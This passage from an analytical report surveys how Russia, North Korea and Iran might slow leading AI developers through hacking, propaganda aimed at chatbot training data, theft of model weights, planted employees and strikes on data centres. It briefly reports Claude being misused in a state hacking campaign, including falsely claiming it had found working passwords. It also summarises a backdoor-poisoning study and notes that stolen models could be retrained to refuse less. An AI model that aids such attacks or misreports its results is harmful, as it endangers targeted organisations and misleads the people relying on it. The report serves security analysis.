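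Both thefts also involved a weakness that AI companies share. According to *North Korean operatives stole $2 billion last year* (Gerut, 2026), the Bybit thieves got in through the laptop of a developer at an outside software supplier. Binance at first blamed an engineer's laptop, then found that the hackers had broken in at other points too.

North Korean hackers have already reached a leading AI developer by tampering with software it used. In March 2026 they took over the account of a maintainer of Axios, a free package that programmers download about 100 million times a week, and published malicious versions of it. Google attributed the attack to a North Korean group. The malicious versions were available for only about three hours, but one ran in a system that OpenAI used to certify its Mac applications as genuine. OpenAI found no sign that the hackers had stolen data or altered its products.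 It replaced the certificate and gave users about a month to update their applications. The hackers probably weren't targeting OpenAI, and the attack caused it some inconvenience but no reported delay to its models.

### Iran's attacks on industrial controls

Iranian hackers have concentrated on programmable logic controllers, the small computers that run pumps, valves and other machinery. Many of these controllers are connected to the internet with little protection. In spring 2026, during the war with the United States and Israel, hackers disrupted several American oil, gas and water sites. Some sites had to shut down processes and operate by hand, as Lyngaas (2026) reported in *Iran-linked hackers have disrupted multiple US industrial sites*.

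A larger wave followed in July. The American cyber agency CISA counted more than 100 internet-connected water and wastewater systems that hackers targeted that month in at least 12 states, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026). Minnesota had by far the most known attacks. Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Iran’s Cyberattack on American Water Infrastructure* (2026), which summarises a study by the think tank CSIS, lists 36 there and 9 in Michigan.

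CISA says none of the July attacks caused significant disruption. That may be true nationally, but in some towns, according to a source quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), hackers locked operators out of their equipment, which led to boil-water notices and forced utilities to work by hand for long periods. The disruption was shorter in Braham, Minnesota, where staff noticed a faulty well, restored a backup and restarted the plant in 90 minutes, according to ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls*. The town's water tower holds about two days' supply, so residents did not lose water.

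Officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer that American intelligence agencies had judged that Iran was probably behind the Minnesota attacks. The federal government had not formally confirmed this by early August, according to the University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (2026).

An October attack on hundreds of French supermarkets is closer to what a data centre might face. Hackers linked to Iran tampered with refrigeration controllers and forced the units to heat and defrost continuously, apparently to spoil the food. *Iran-Linked Hackers Escalate Campaign Targeting U.S. and U.K. Water and Energy Systems* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes the attack and a wider campaign by the same group, which in 2023 mostly defaced the screens of one manufacturer's devices but can now attack equipment from several manufacturers.

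In some of the attacks in the United States, hackers changed the controllers' software so that machinery could become unsafe while operators still saw normal displays. The same change in a data centre's cooling plant could delay the staff's response, though the chips have their own temperature sensors. Iranian hackers have mostly targeted devices that anyone could find on the internet. The local water utility that supplies a leading data centre's cooling system may have many such devices, even though the data centre itself should have few.

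### How state hackers use AI

Most reports by AI companies and security researchers on the hackers they catch using AI describe them doing familiar work faster. In early 2025 Google reported that Iranian groups were the heaviest state-backed users of its Gemini model, mostly for research, translation and writing, while Russian groups used it little. North Korean groups used it to research targets and to support their fake job applicants. Google found that the groups became more productive but gained no new abilities.

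OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about CyberAv3ngers, the Iranian group blamed for the attacks on American water systems. In 2024 it found that accounts linked to the group had been used to ask ChatGPT about industrial controllers. OpenAI judged that the answers gave the group only limited help, which it could have got without AI. A year later OpenAI wrote that hackers in general "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster".

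Automation that saves attackers labour can also make their attacks more successful. Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* (2025) gives a click rate of 54 percent for fraudulent emails automated with AI, against 12 percent for ordinary ones. If that held in practice, a group could get more than four times as many victims to click with the same number of emails. The Binance thieves may also have benefited from AI. Researchers suspect, but have not confirmed, that it helps TraderTraitor choose which companies to rob, according to EconoTimes' *AI Helps North Korean Hackers Target High-Value Crypto Firms* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report.

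There is less evidence that AI lets hackers do things they could not do before. In 2025 Ukrainian investigators found a program that used a language model to write its commands while running on a victim's computer. Google later attributed the program to APT28, a Russian military intelligence group, and said it was the first malware the company had seen use a language model in a live operation. The model was a version of Qwen, the Chinese open-weight family that Yandex also used. The method was new, but the commands collected information and documents, as ordinary malware does.

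Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state group had gone considerably further, using the company's Claude model against about 30 organisations, with the AI doing 80 to 90 percent of the work. The hackers broke into only a few, partly because Claude sometimes wrongly reported that it had found working passwords. Saving that much labour begins to create a new capability, because a small team can run more operations at once than it could have staffed. In May 2026 Google reported that criminals had probably used AI to develop an attack on a flaw that the software's makers did not know about.

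Threat reports from OpenAI and Anthropic mostly cover people who use the companies' own services. A group running an open-weight model on its own chips would not appear in the companies' records, so the hackers with the best security habits are the least likely to be reported.

### The 32-step test

Controlled tests give a better idea of what models could do for skilled attackers. The UK AI Security Institute built a simulated company network that an attacker can take over completely in 32 steps, and estimated that a human expert would need 14 to 20 hours to do so. In a March 2026 paper, the Institute compared models released over 18 months, giving each the same amount of computing. GPT-4o, from 2024, completed 1.7 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. With ten times as much computing, the best single attempt reached step 22.

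The following month the Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The March paper also included a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial plant, in which the best models averaged fewer than two steps. By May a newer version of Mythos had completed all seven steps in some attempts.

The simulated network was easier to attack than a real one in some important ways. Nobody was defending it, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. The results are therefore good evidence about attacks on poorly defended companies, but much weaker evidence about attacks on an AI developer with a large security team.

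Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, so Russian, North Korean and Iranian hackers could not simply sign up for it. But the Institute estimated that two Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, which suggests that models anyone can download would reach the level of Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. The lag could be longer for difficult tasks with many steps, but if this extrapolation is roughly right, all three states may already have such a model or will soon.

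### Older models against newer defences

Defenders get the best models first and can use them to fix their software before attackers get similar ones. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to examine Firefox and fixed 271 security flaws in a single release. Attackers who obtain a similar model five months later will not be able to exploit those flaws in updated copies of Firefox.

The benefit of finding flaws before attackers do depends on how quickly people install the fixes. Suppose a defender's model finds a flaw, the software's maker fixes it at once, and attackers get an equally good model five months later. A company that installs the fix within a week is safe from that flaw by the time attackers get the model. A water utility that takes two years is exposed for 19 months. It may be exposed for longer, because a published fix gives attackers a strong hint about where the flaw was.

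AI is likely to widen the gap between well-defended and badly defended organisations. Leading AI developers have the newest models, plenty of money and staff who know how to use both, so they should gain more than a state that has to rely on an older model. The suppliers they depend on will often be in a worse position. These include electricity companies, water utilities, cooling contractors and volunteers who maintain free software, and some have barely any security staff.

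AI would also help the three states unequally. Russia already has hackers who could take over a network like the one in the Institute's test, so a good model would mostly let it carry out more attacks. Iran has often relied on easy targets, and a model that could guide its hackers through an unfamiliar network would let them attack more difficult ones. It would also do this for North Korean groups that lack TraderTraitor's skills.

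### The Pravda network and chatbots

Influence operations could slow an AI project by turning voters or officials against it, or could try to change the answers AI models give. Russia's Pravda network seems designed to change those answers. This group of websites has published millions of articles aimed at more than 80 countries, mostly repeating Russian state media. In *Eight ways AI will shape geopolitics in 2026* (Brooking, deBlanc-Knowles and colleagues, 2026), Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council argues that no human will ever read most of these articles, and that they are meant for the software that collects AI training data.

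Brooking says the strategy is working, and cites research by the Atlantic Council and the group CheckFirst that found Pravda articles cited in Wikipedia and by major chatbots. Studies that measured the effect disagree about its size:

- NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots in 2025 on 15 false claims that the network had spread. They repeated the claims in about 33 percent of 450 answers.
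- Researchers writing in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* tested four chatbots the same year. About 5 percent of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8 percent referred to Pravda sites.
- The Institute for Strategic Dialogue put 300 questions about the war in Ukraine to four chatbots and found that about 18 percent of the answers cited sources linked to the Russian state.

The wording of the questions probably explains much of the difference. NewsGuard wrote its questions around false claims, and some of them assumed the claim was true. The Harvard study found that chatbots cited Pravda mostly on obscure subjects, where few reliable sources existed. The chatbots probably found those articles by searching the web, in which case a company can fix the problem by blocking the sites. Propaganda that a model learned during training would be harder to remove.

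Brooking also points to research by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute on how little false data it takes to "poison" a model. In the experiment, published in 2025, about 250 documents were enough to make models of several sizes produce gibberish when a prompt contained a particular phrase. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The researchers did not try to change what a model says about a war, so the result does not show that a few hundred Pravda articles could do that.

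None of this would delay the training of a better model by much. Public opposition to data centres might delay it more, and that opposition is already strong without foreign help. Data Center Watch, an American research project, counted $64 billion in projects that local opposition had blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. There is little public evidence that Russia, North Korea or Iran has run a sustained campaign against data centres or AI development, and the propaganda bots in *AI 2027* are fictional.

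A Russian campaign against data centres would have a precedent in the energy industry. In January 2017 American intelligence agencies reported that the Russian broadcaster RT had run programmes against fracking, a method of extracting oil and gas, and suggested that the Russian government was worried about competition for Gazprom, its state gas company. Fracking also had many sincere opponents in America, so RT's contribution is almost impossible to separate from theirs. A campaign against data centres would present the same difficulty, and a government could easily dismiss residents worried about their water and electricity bills by exaggerating Russia's role.

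## Theft of model weights and research secrets

Hackers who break into an AI company could copy its best model instead of disrupting its work. The company might resume normal work within days, but it could never get the copy back. Theft may also be the only way for Russia, North Korea or Iran to obtain a leading model that its developer refuses to sell them.

### Files and ideas

A model's weights are the product of its developer's spending on chips, data and research. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids this spending and, to run the model, needs only chips and a description of its architecture, which RAND thinks the thief might be able to work out from the weights.

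A thief can also target algorithmic secrets, the methods that make training cheaper or models better. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, cite research finding that better methods halved the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Some of the most valuable methods are simple. Experts at their workshop thought that an idea like the one behind the transformer, the design used in almost all current language models, could leak through an overheard phone call.

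In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, Dean (2025) puts the size of important secrets at about 1 kilobyte a month and that of model weights at 2 terabytes. He describes the weights as around a million times larger, but his figures give two billion. He estimates that about 1,000 employees of a leading American company have broad access to its secrets and could probably reproduce them from memory. He thinks a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might be enough to get some of them.

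A developer can protect weights by keeping them on a few guarded servers and slowing the connections out of them, but it has no comparable way to stop an engineer who changes jobs from taking research secrets along. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain protects its weights this way after the Chinese theft, and Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that copying its next model, a file of about 10 terabytes, would then take more than three months.

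Research secrets are easier to steal than model weights, but they are much less useful to a country with too few chips to train large models.

### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

Security experts usually discuss these thefts using a scale that RAND developed from interviews with 32 specialists. It has five classes of attacker, called operational capacities (OC1 to OC5), and five security levels (SL1 to SL5). A developer at a given security level can probably defeat attackers in the class with the same number.

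| Class | Typical attacker | People and time | Budget for one operation | Defence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicate or disloyal employee | Ten people, several months | Up to $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4 | Leading state hackers on a standard operation | 100 people, a year | Up to $10 million | SL4 |
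| OC5 | The most capable states on a top priority | 1,000 people, several years | Up to $1 billion | SL5 |

The first two levels are mostly ordinary good practice. At SL3, employees can use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and an attacker has to get through two independent layers of security. SL4 requires four layers and SL5 requires eight. At SL5, the developer also keeps the weights on a network that connects to the outside world only when customers are using the model. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

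The scale is least certain at the top. Some of RAND's experts thought SL3 would stop every attacker, while others thought no defence would seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

The classes describe operations, not countries, so the following placements are rough judgements:

- **Russia** can carry out OC4 operations routinely and probably a few at OC5. In 2020 its foreign intelligence service, the SVR, hid malicious code in an update from the American software company SolarWinds and used it to enter several US government departments. Microsoft's president estimated that at least 1,000 engineers had worked on the attack.
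- **North Korea** probably belongs in OC4. RAND cites a 2015 claim that it spent $400 million to $800 million a year on cyber operations, so a single OC5 operation could have cost more than its whole budget. The $1.5 billion that it stole from Bybit in 2025 would have covered one, but OC5 also requires access and expertise that take decades to build.
- **Iran** probably falls between OC3 and OC4. Its hackers have state support and patience, but they have mostly attacked poorly protected equipment.

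A developer would need SL4 to be reasonably safe from all three countries' standard operations, and SL5 if the Russian government made stealing the developer's model a top priority.

### What developers claim to withstand

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard covers criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and the company's own employees, according to a list quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). It covers state programmes only if they use "broad-based and non-targeted techniques", so a Russian operation designed specifically to steal from Anthropic would fall outside it. Anthropic said it expected to need a higher standard against such attackers later.

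Google DeepMind's 2025 framework uses RAND's security levels, recommending about SL2 for models that could greatly help hackers or weapon makers, SL3 for models that could speed up AI research considerably, and SL4 for models that could automate it. That order makes sense against a competitor such as China, but it is the wrong way round against a spoiler such as Russia, which would get more use from a model that excels at hacking than from one that excels at AI research.

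According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some other developers commit only to stopping crime syndicates and insiders, which corresponds to SL3, while others have made no public commitment. Experts convened by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) complained that many laboratories still had security closer to that of a university or a start-up. Dean thought that OpenAI and Anthropic were at SL2 in December 2024 and that Google might be at SL3. His standard is demanding, since a company meets it only if it has a 95 percent chance of defeating an attempt to steal its weights within two months.

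According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the EU's AI Act now requires providers of the most capable models to protect them against theft, and an accompanying code of practice calls for providers to set security goals based on foreseeable threats. A provider could presumably meet that duty without being able to stop a theft by the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service.

Published commitments are an imperfect guide to real security, because companies have good reason to keep the details secret. In a September 2026 test, researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI and reached its private code, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026). Code is easier to reach than weights because many more employees need it, so the test does not show that the researchers could have taken a model.

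### Known thefts, leaks and copies

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of anyone stealing a model's weights as of December 2025. RAND counts at least one earlier leak of a leading model, and arguably two. Meta's first Llama model appeared online in March 2023, a week after the company began sharing it with approved researchers, and a model from the French company Mistral leaked in January 2024. Neither leak is known to have involved a government.

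In early 2023 a hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied employees' discussions of the company's technology. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing confidential files about the company's AI computing systems to benefit China.

The best-known Russian break-in at a major AI company was at Microsoft. In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed that an SVR group it calls Midnight Blizzard had read the emails of senior staff, and it later said the group had also accessed some of its source code. There is no public evidence that the group was looking for AI models.

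The lack of confirmed weight thefts is only weak evidence that none have occurred. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft. Many national security experts told RAND that governments had never disclosed the vast majority of the most sophisticated state attacks the experts knew about.

A developer can also copy some of a model's abilities without breaking in, by training its own model on the better model's answers. This is called distillation. The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Anthropic accused seven Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude without permission, and attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba. Xakep's *Anthropic и власти США обвиняют китайские компании в дистилляции ИИ-моделей* (2026) reports that three American security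 agencies made similar accusations and said the Chinese government probably knew.

Russia can benefit, without taking part, when Chinese companies train their models on the answers of American ones. Anthropic says Alibaba trained its Qwen models on Claude's answers, and the Russian company Yandex has already built one of its models on an open-weight version of Qwen. If Chinese companies publish models they improved this way, Russia, North Korea and Iran can download them.

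### North Korean employees under false names

North Korea also gets people into Western companies by having thousands of its programmers apply for remote jobs under stolen or invented identities. Accomplices keep the employers' laptops running in their own homes, so that the programmers appear to be working from the country they claim to live in. RAND lists planted job candidates among the ways to steal weights, along with bribery and extortion.

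Christina Chapman, who kept such laptops at her home in Arizona, helped North Koreans get work at 309 American companies and bring in more than $17 million. A judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison in July 2025. In December 2024, US prosecutors charged 14 North Koreans over a similar scheme that allegedly earned at least $88 million over six years.

Company reports suggest there are many more such workers. The security firm CrowdStrike said in August 2025 that these workers had infiltrated more than 320 companies in 12 months, over three times as many as in the year before. In December 2025, Amazon said it had stopped more than 1,800 suspected North Koreans from joining since April 2024, but one person can apply under several names, so the number of people was probably smaller.

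AI companies have been among the targets. Okta, which sells login security, linked about 130 false identities to more than 6,500 job interviews and saw interviews at AI companies increase markedly from 2023. In June 2025 American prosecutors said that someone abroad had used an employee's laptop to copy restricted technical data from a Californian defence contractor that makes AI-powered equipment. There is no public evidence that a North Korean worker has reached a frontier model's weights.

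Most of these workers seem to want a salary, and a remote contractor who maintains a website should have no access to a model's weights. But the contractor might learn a secret just by reading internal documents or chatting with researchers. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted worried most about this kind of human access.

AI has also made the deception easier. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Koreans who seemed unable to write basic code or professional English by themselves were using Claude to pass interviews and keep technical jobs at large American companies.

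### Running a stolen model and training its successor

Suppose a government with 1,000 modern AI chips steals a model with 1 trillion parameters, which fills about 1 terabyte. A server with eight 141-gigabyte chips has 1,128 gigabytes of memory, barely enough to hold the model. The government could run 125 copies, one on each server.

A model performs roughly two operations per parameter for every token, or fragment of a word, that it writes. If each chip sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second, the upper limit for all of them would be

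(1,000 × 4 × 10^14) ÷ (2 × 10^12) = 200,000 tokens a second.

At 50 tokens a second per task, the 125 copies could together run 4,000 tasks at once. Chips are much less efficient at generating text than at training, so a few hundred tasks is a safer estimate, but even that would match the staff of a large hacking unit.

Training a comparable model from scratch is a different matter. At 5 × 10^26 operations, it would take

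(5 × 10^26) ÷ (1,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 1.25 × 10^9 seconds,

or about 40 years. By T1's count, all the AI chips in Russia together would need between six and seven years. If Russia really had ten times as many, they could finish in eight months, but only by doing nothing else.

The thief could still change the stolen model. Training it further on 100 million tokens, several hundred long books' worth of text, would take about 6 × 10^20 operations, which 1,000 chips could perform in under half an hour. This would be enough to adapt the model to a particular kind of work or make it less likely to refuse dangerous requests, but not to make it much more capable.

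### Hacking and weapons work

These figures support part of the argument that theft is useless to a country without a serious AI project. *AI 2027* makes that argument about Russia and algorithmic secrets, where it is mostly right. The argument is much weaker for weights, because a government can use a finished model for hacking or weapons research without training another.

Some people already use AI models available over the internet for weapons work and cyberattacks. Anthropic found users in Russia, China and Yemen who were developing weapons software with Claude or using it to support weapons programmes, according to LBC's *Anthropic disrupted 'malicious use' of AI for cyberattacks* (2026). The company also described hackers who resembled Midnight Blizzard and used AI at nearly every stage of their attacks on Ukrainian officials and soldiers.

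Anthropic could see what these users were doing and shut them out. Chinese services are also risky. Xakep reports that DeepSeek secretly passed some of its users' requests to Anthropic's model, Claude, and that these included working credentials for a Russian government database. A government that ran a stolen model on its own servers would avoid both problems.

However, an open-weight model would give it the same privacy for free. Stolen weights are valuable only to the extent that they outperform the best model anyone can download, which trails the frontier on cyber tasks by an estimated four to seven months. That estimate is uncertain. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) notes that British and American testers based the overall cyber score of Kimi K3, a leading Chinese open-weight model, on a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

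The size of the gap also shows why slowing a theft is useful. If downloadable models are four months behind and copying the file takes three months, the thief gains a lead of about one month over downloadable models. The lead would be larger if the thief took a model that the developer had not yet released or had withheld as too dangerous.

### Selling the model or giving it away

A thief that cannot make full use of a stolen model could pass it to someone who can. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues raise this possibility for research secrets, which a country with few chips might sell or transfer to one with more. China is the obvious recipient of stolen models or secrets, because it has enough chips to run many copies of a model and use them for AI research.

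The cost of training gives a rough idea of the price of stolen weights. The 5 × 10^26 operations in the example would take about 350 million chip-hours, or roughly $700 million at $2 an hour. A buyer might pay more to save time, or much less if it expected to have an equally good model soon.

Stolen weights would be awkward to sell because the seller could not prove that nobody had tampered with the file or that no other copies would be sold, although it could let the buyer test the model remotely. China also might not need a supplier. RAND cites testimony by Christopher Wray, then FBI director, which implied that China had more than 175,000 hackers.

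North Korea seems the most likely to sell stolen AI secrets, since its hackers already steal for money and it has little other use for the secrets. Russia might prefer to trade a stolen model to China for chips or political support, but only if Russia's leaders trusted China.

### Publishing the weights

A spoiler could also publish the stolen weights online. The developer would immediately and permanently lose exclusive control of the model, and the spoiler would not need any AI chips to do this.

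The theft of hacking tools from the US National Security Agency is a precedent, because it let adversaries use tools that the agency had spent years developing. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers, whose identity is still unknown, published many of the tools in April 2017. Within three months, North Korea had used one of them in the WannaCry attack and Russia had used the same one in NotPetya. RAND says WannaCry infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries.

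A government that leaked stolen model weights could easily deny it. In 2016 Russian military intelligence published emails stolen from the Democratic Party while posing as a lone Romanian hacker. Many people believe that AI models should be open to everyone, so a fictional activist would be a believable culprit.

The leader would keep some of its advantage after publication. A company with a million chips could still run about 1,000 times as many copies as a country with 1,000 chips. It would also probably have a better model within months, so the timing of publication would matter a great deal. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would give a country a decisive military advantage only if it brought a sudden leap in ability, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress. Publishing a model just after such a leap would give China a chance to catch up.

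The published model would also be available to the publisher's enemies. Ukraine or criminals could use it against Russia. WannaCry infected about 1,000 computers at Russia's interior ministry, and NotPetya, which Russia had launched, spread to the Russian oil company Rosneft. North Korea has far fewer computers connected to the internet, so it would have less to fear from releasing a dangerous model.

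## Physical attacks on data centres, power and cables

A thief can copy a model, but the chips that run it stay in one place, where an attacker can find them. The plans for OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, put more than 450,000 Nvidia GB200 chips in eight buildings that draw about 1.2 gigawatts. Each chip has roughly 2.5 times the computing power of an H100, so the finished site would hold more than 5 percent of the world's 20 million H100 equivalents.

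The United Arab Emirates (UAE) plans a 5-gigawatt data-centre campus with American companies. At full capacity it could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand, according to Zanon (2026) in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*. The Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* puts the cost of each gigawatt at $50 billion or more, largely because of the chips.

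The table gives rough estimates of how long it would take to restore each weak point, assuming the owner can pay and nobody attacks again.

| Weak point | Months to restore | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Building full of AI chips | 6 to 24 | Other customers have already ordered most new chips |
| Main transformers | 1 to 30 | Repairs can take weeks, but the average wait for a new large transformer was 128 weeks in 2025, according to the consultancy Wood Mackenzie |
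| Cooling plant | Less than 1 to 12 | Pumps are easy to replace, large chillers are not |
| Undersea cable | Usually less than 1 | Repair ships need good weather and permission to work |
| Leading chip factory | 24 to 48 | Very few companies can build or equip one |

An attack would usually delay an AI project by less time than it kept the site out of service. Suppose a developer plans a 90-day training run that uses all five of its equally sized sites. If it lost one before starting, the run would take about 112 days on the other four, a delay of about three weeks. If the lost site held half the developer's chips, the run would take 180 days.

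Cutting an undersea cable might not delay a training run in a single data centre, because the chips there do not use the cable to communicate with each other. Destroying a chip factory would leave existing data centres running but cut the supply of new chips to every developer that bought from it.

### Iranian drones and Amazon's data centres

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones struck two data centres in the UAE belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other organisations. Another drone landed near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. Tom's Hardware reported in *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* that the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, called this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size.

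AWS at first reported only that "objects" had hit one site and caused sparks and fire, in a notice quoted in 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai*. The fire department then shut off the power, including the generators.

The direct damage may have been modest. One site lost 14 racks of servers, according to internal reports cited in Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage*. But the fire-suppression systems flooded equipment, and the cooling failed.

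AWS divides each region into at least three zones, so that a fire or power cut in one leaves the others working. All the zones in a region are within 100 kilometres of each other, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). A country firing drones at the whole area can therefore hit more than one zone. The Iranian strikes disabled two of the three zones in the UAE at once, and the standard recovery plans failed as a result, as TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains.

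Two days after the strikes, AWS said that recovery in the UAE was progressing. In April the Bahrain region lost a second zone and went completely offline. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that on 15 September AWS admitted it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones. AWS was still working on the other two UAE zones and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027. The Wall Street Journal counted five restored services in each country that month, with more than 130 still disrupted in Abu Dhabi and 140 in Bahrain.

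The war probably explains part of the delay, since Amazon has little reason to install expensive equipment where another drone may hit it. The same damage in a country at peace might take much less time to repair. Most customers had moved their work to other regions before AWS gave up on the data.

Iran's Revolutionary Guards have claimed several more attacks on Amazon in Bahrain. NDTV's *Iran claims it attacked Amazon data centre in Bahrain* reports claims on a Wednesday and a Friday. Altawell (2026), in *Iran’s IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*, reports another on Tuesday 21 July, this time of an attack with cruise missiles. The Guards said they had destroyed the site on at least two of these occasions, though they may have meant different buildings. No independent source had verified the July claim when Altawell reported it.

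### Cloud services and AI projects

According to Haranas's *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (2026), the Guards justified the attacks by citing Amazon's support for the American military. In late March they named 18 companies as future targets, including Microsoft, Nvidia and the Emirati AI company G42. IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations* quotes the Guards' claim that American technology and AI companies were "the primary element in designing and tracking assassination targets".

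Iran's Mehr News argues that a data centre loses the immunity of a civilian facility if it serves military as well as economic purposes. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* reports that the American military ran an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude on AWS, but has not disclosed whether the strikes affected its work.

The known victims were mostly customers of banks, payment services, taxi apps and food-delivery companies. There is no public report that the strikes interrupted frontier model training. They were therefore wartime attacks on a cloud company, not an attempt to stop a rival from reaching superintelligence. Ukraine's October strikes on Yandex's supercomputers did far more direct damage to AI, though they too were part of a war rather than an AI race.

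Iran later threatened AI projects more directly. In April its armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE, the first gigawatt of the Emirati campus, as a potential target, with a map and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." According to the Reuters report *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, two people confirmed the location, which had not been public and is near an air base that hosts American troops.

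In October the speaker of Iran's parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, said Iran was creating a "Persian Gulf Data Authority" to punish anyone in the region who gave money, land or energy to AI companies that helped Iran's enemies. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that he made this threat and that work on more than $100 billion of AI projects in the Gulf has continued without broad stoppages. The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE are expected to open before the end of 2026.

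Future investment is less certain. Insurance costs have risen sharply, and a consultant told EnterpriseAM that the boards of several international developers had become more cautious. The Wall Street Journal reported that in September OpenAI had still not signed a lease for the campus, although it was expected to take a fifth of it. OpenAI told Reuters that it was making good progress with the UAE.

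### From the Gulf to Texas

The attacks show that a weaker state can put data centres run by one of the world's richest companies out of action for months, even in a country that hosts American forces. But the Gulf sites are within about 320 kilometres of Iran, which fired more than 2,800 drones and missiles at the UAE during the war. Abilene, Texas, is more than 11,000 kilometres from Iran, which has no known missile that can reach it.

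Russia and North Korea both have missiles that could reach a data centre in Texas, but they are built to carry nuclear warheads, and American commanders could not know what an incoming missile carried until it landed. Russia could also fire conventional cruise missiles from submarines or bombers. Either kind of strike would be an open act of war against the United States, and destroying a data centre would be a small gain for that risk.

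Smuggling the weapons in would be cheaper and easier to deny. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with 117 small drones that it had hidden in lorries inside Russia. One of the bases was more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. The operation took about 18 months to prepare and required people inside Russia, but no long-range missiles. Russia's intelligence services could probably organise something similar in America on a smaller scale.

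A data centre's power supply might be an easier target than the building. In April 2013 gunmen fired at the Metcalf substation in California and disabled 17 transformers. The utility avoided a major blackout by rerouting electricity, then took 27 days to repair the damage. Nobody has publicly identified the gunmen, which shows that attackers can escape blame on American soil. The case also suggests that repairable damage to a substation takes weeks to fix rather than years.

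### Russian sabotage in Europe

Russia has had much more practice in Europe recently. Seth Jones of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) counted 3 Russian attacks in Europe in 2022, 12 in 2023 and 34 in 2024 in *Russia's Shadow War Against the West* (2025). About a fifth targeted critical infrastructure such as pipelines, undersea cables and the power grid. A separate Associated Press database, which also covers cyber attacks and propaganda, listed 145 incidents by December 2025.

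Both counts depend on officials' judgements about who was responsible, and officials may blame Russia more readily now than they did in 2022. The counts may also miss attacks that looked like accidents. The rise is probably too large for better reporting to explain all of it.

Much of this sabotage is crude. In March 2024 a group of British men set fire to a warehouse in London that held supplies for Ukraine. Their leader had been in contact online with the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, and a court sentenced him to 17 years in prison. In July 2024 parcels containing incendiary devices caught fire at freight depots in Germany, Britain and Poland. Western officials suspected Russian military intelligence of testing a way to attack cargo flights to North America. Russia denies involvement in such attacks.

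Recruits like these could set fire to a cooling plant or a substation, but they would struggle to get inside a well-guarded data centre. They also make mistakes, and the police often catch them. No publicly known Russian sabotage operation in Europe has targeted an AI data centre.

### Anchors in the Baltic

Damage to cables in the Baltic Sea is harder to attribute, because dragging an anchor is both a plausible method of sabotage and a common accident. Cables around the world have between 150 and 200 faults a year, most of them caused by fishing and anchors.

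| Date and ship | Damage | Repair time | Official finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023, *Newnew Polar Bear* | Finland–Estonia gas pipeline and nearby data cables | About six months for the pipeline | China called it an accident in a storm |
| November 2024, *Yi Peng 3* | Two data cables | About ten days | Swedish investigators could not establish whether it was deliberate |
| December 2024, *Eagle S* | A Finland–Estonia power cable and four data cables | About six months for the power cable | A Finnish court dismissed the charges in October 2025 for lack of jurisdiction |
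| January 2025, *Vezhen* | Latvia–Sweden data cable | About a month | A Swedish prosecutor ruled out sabotage |

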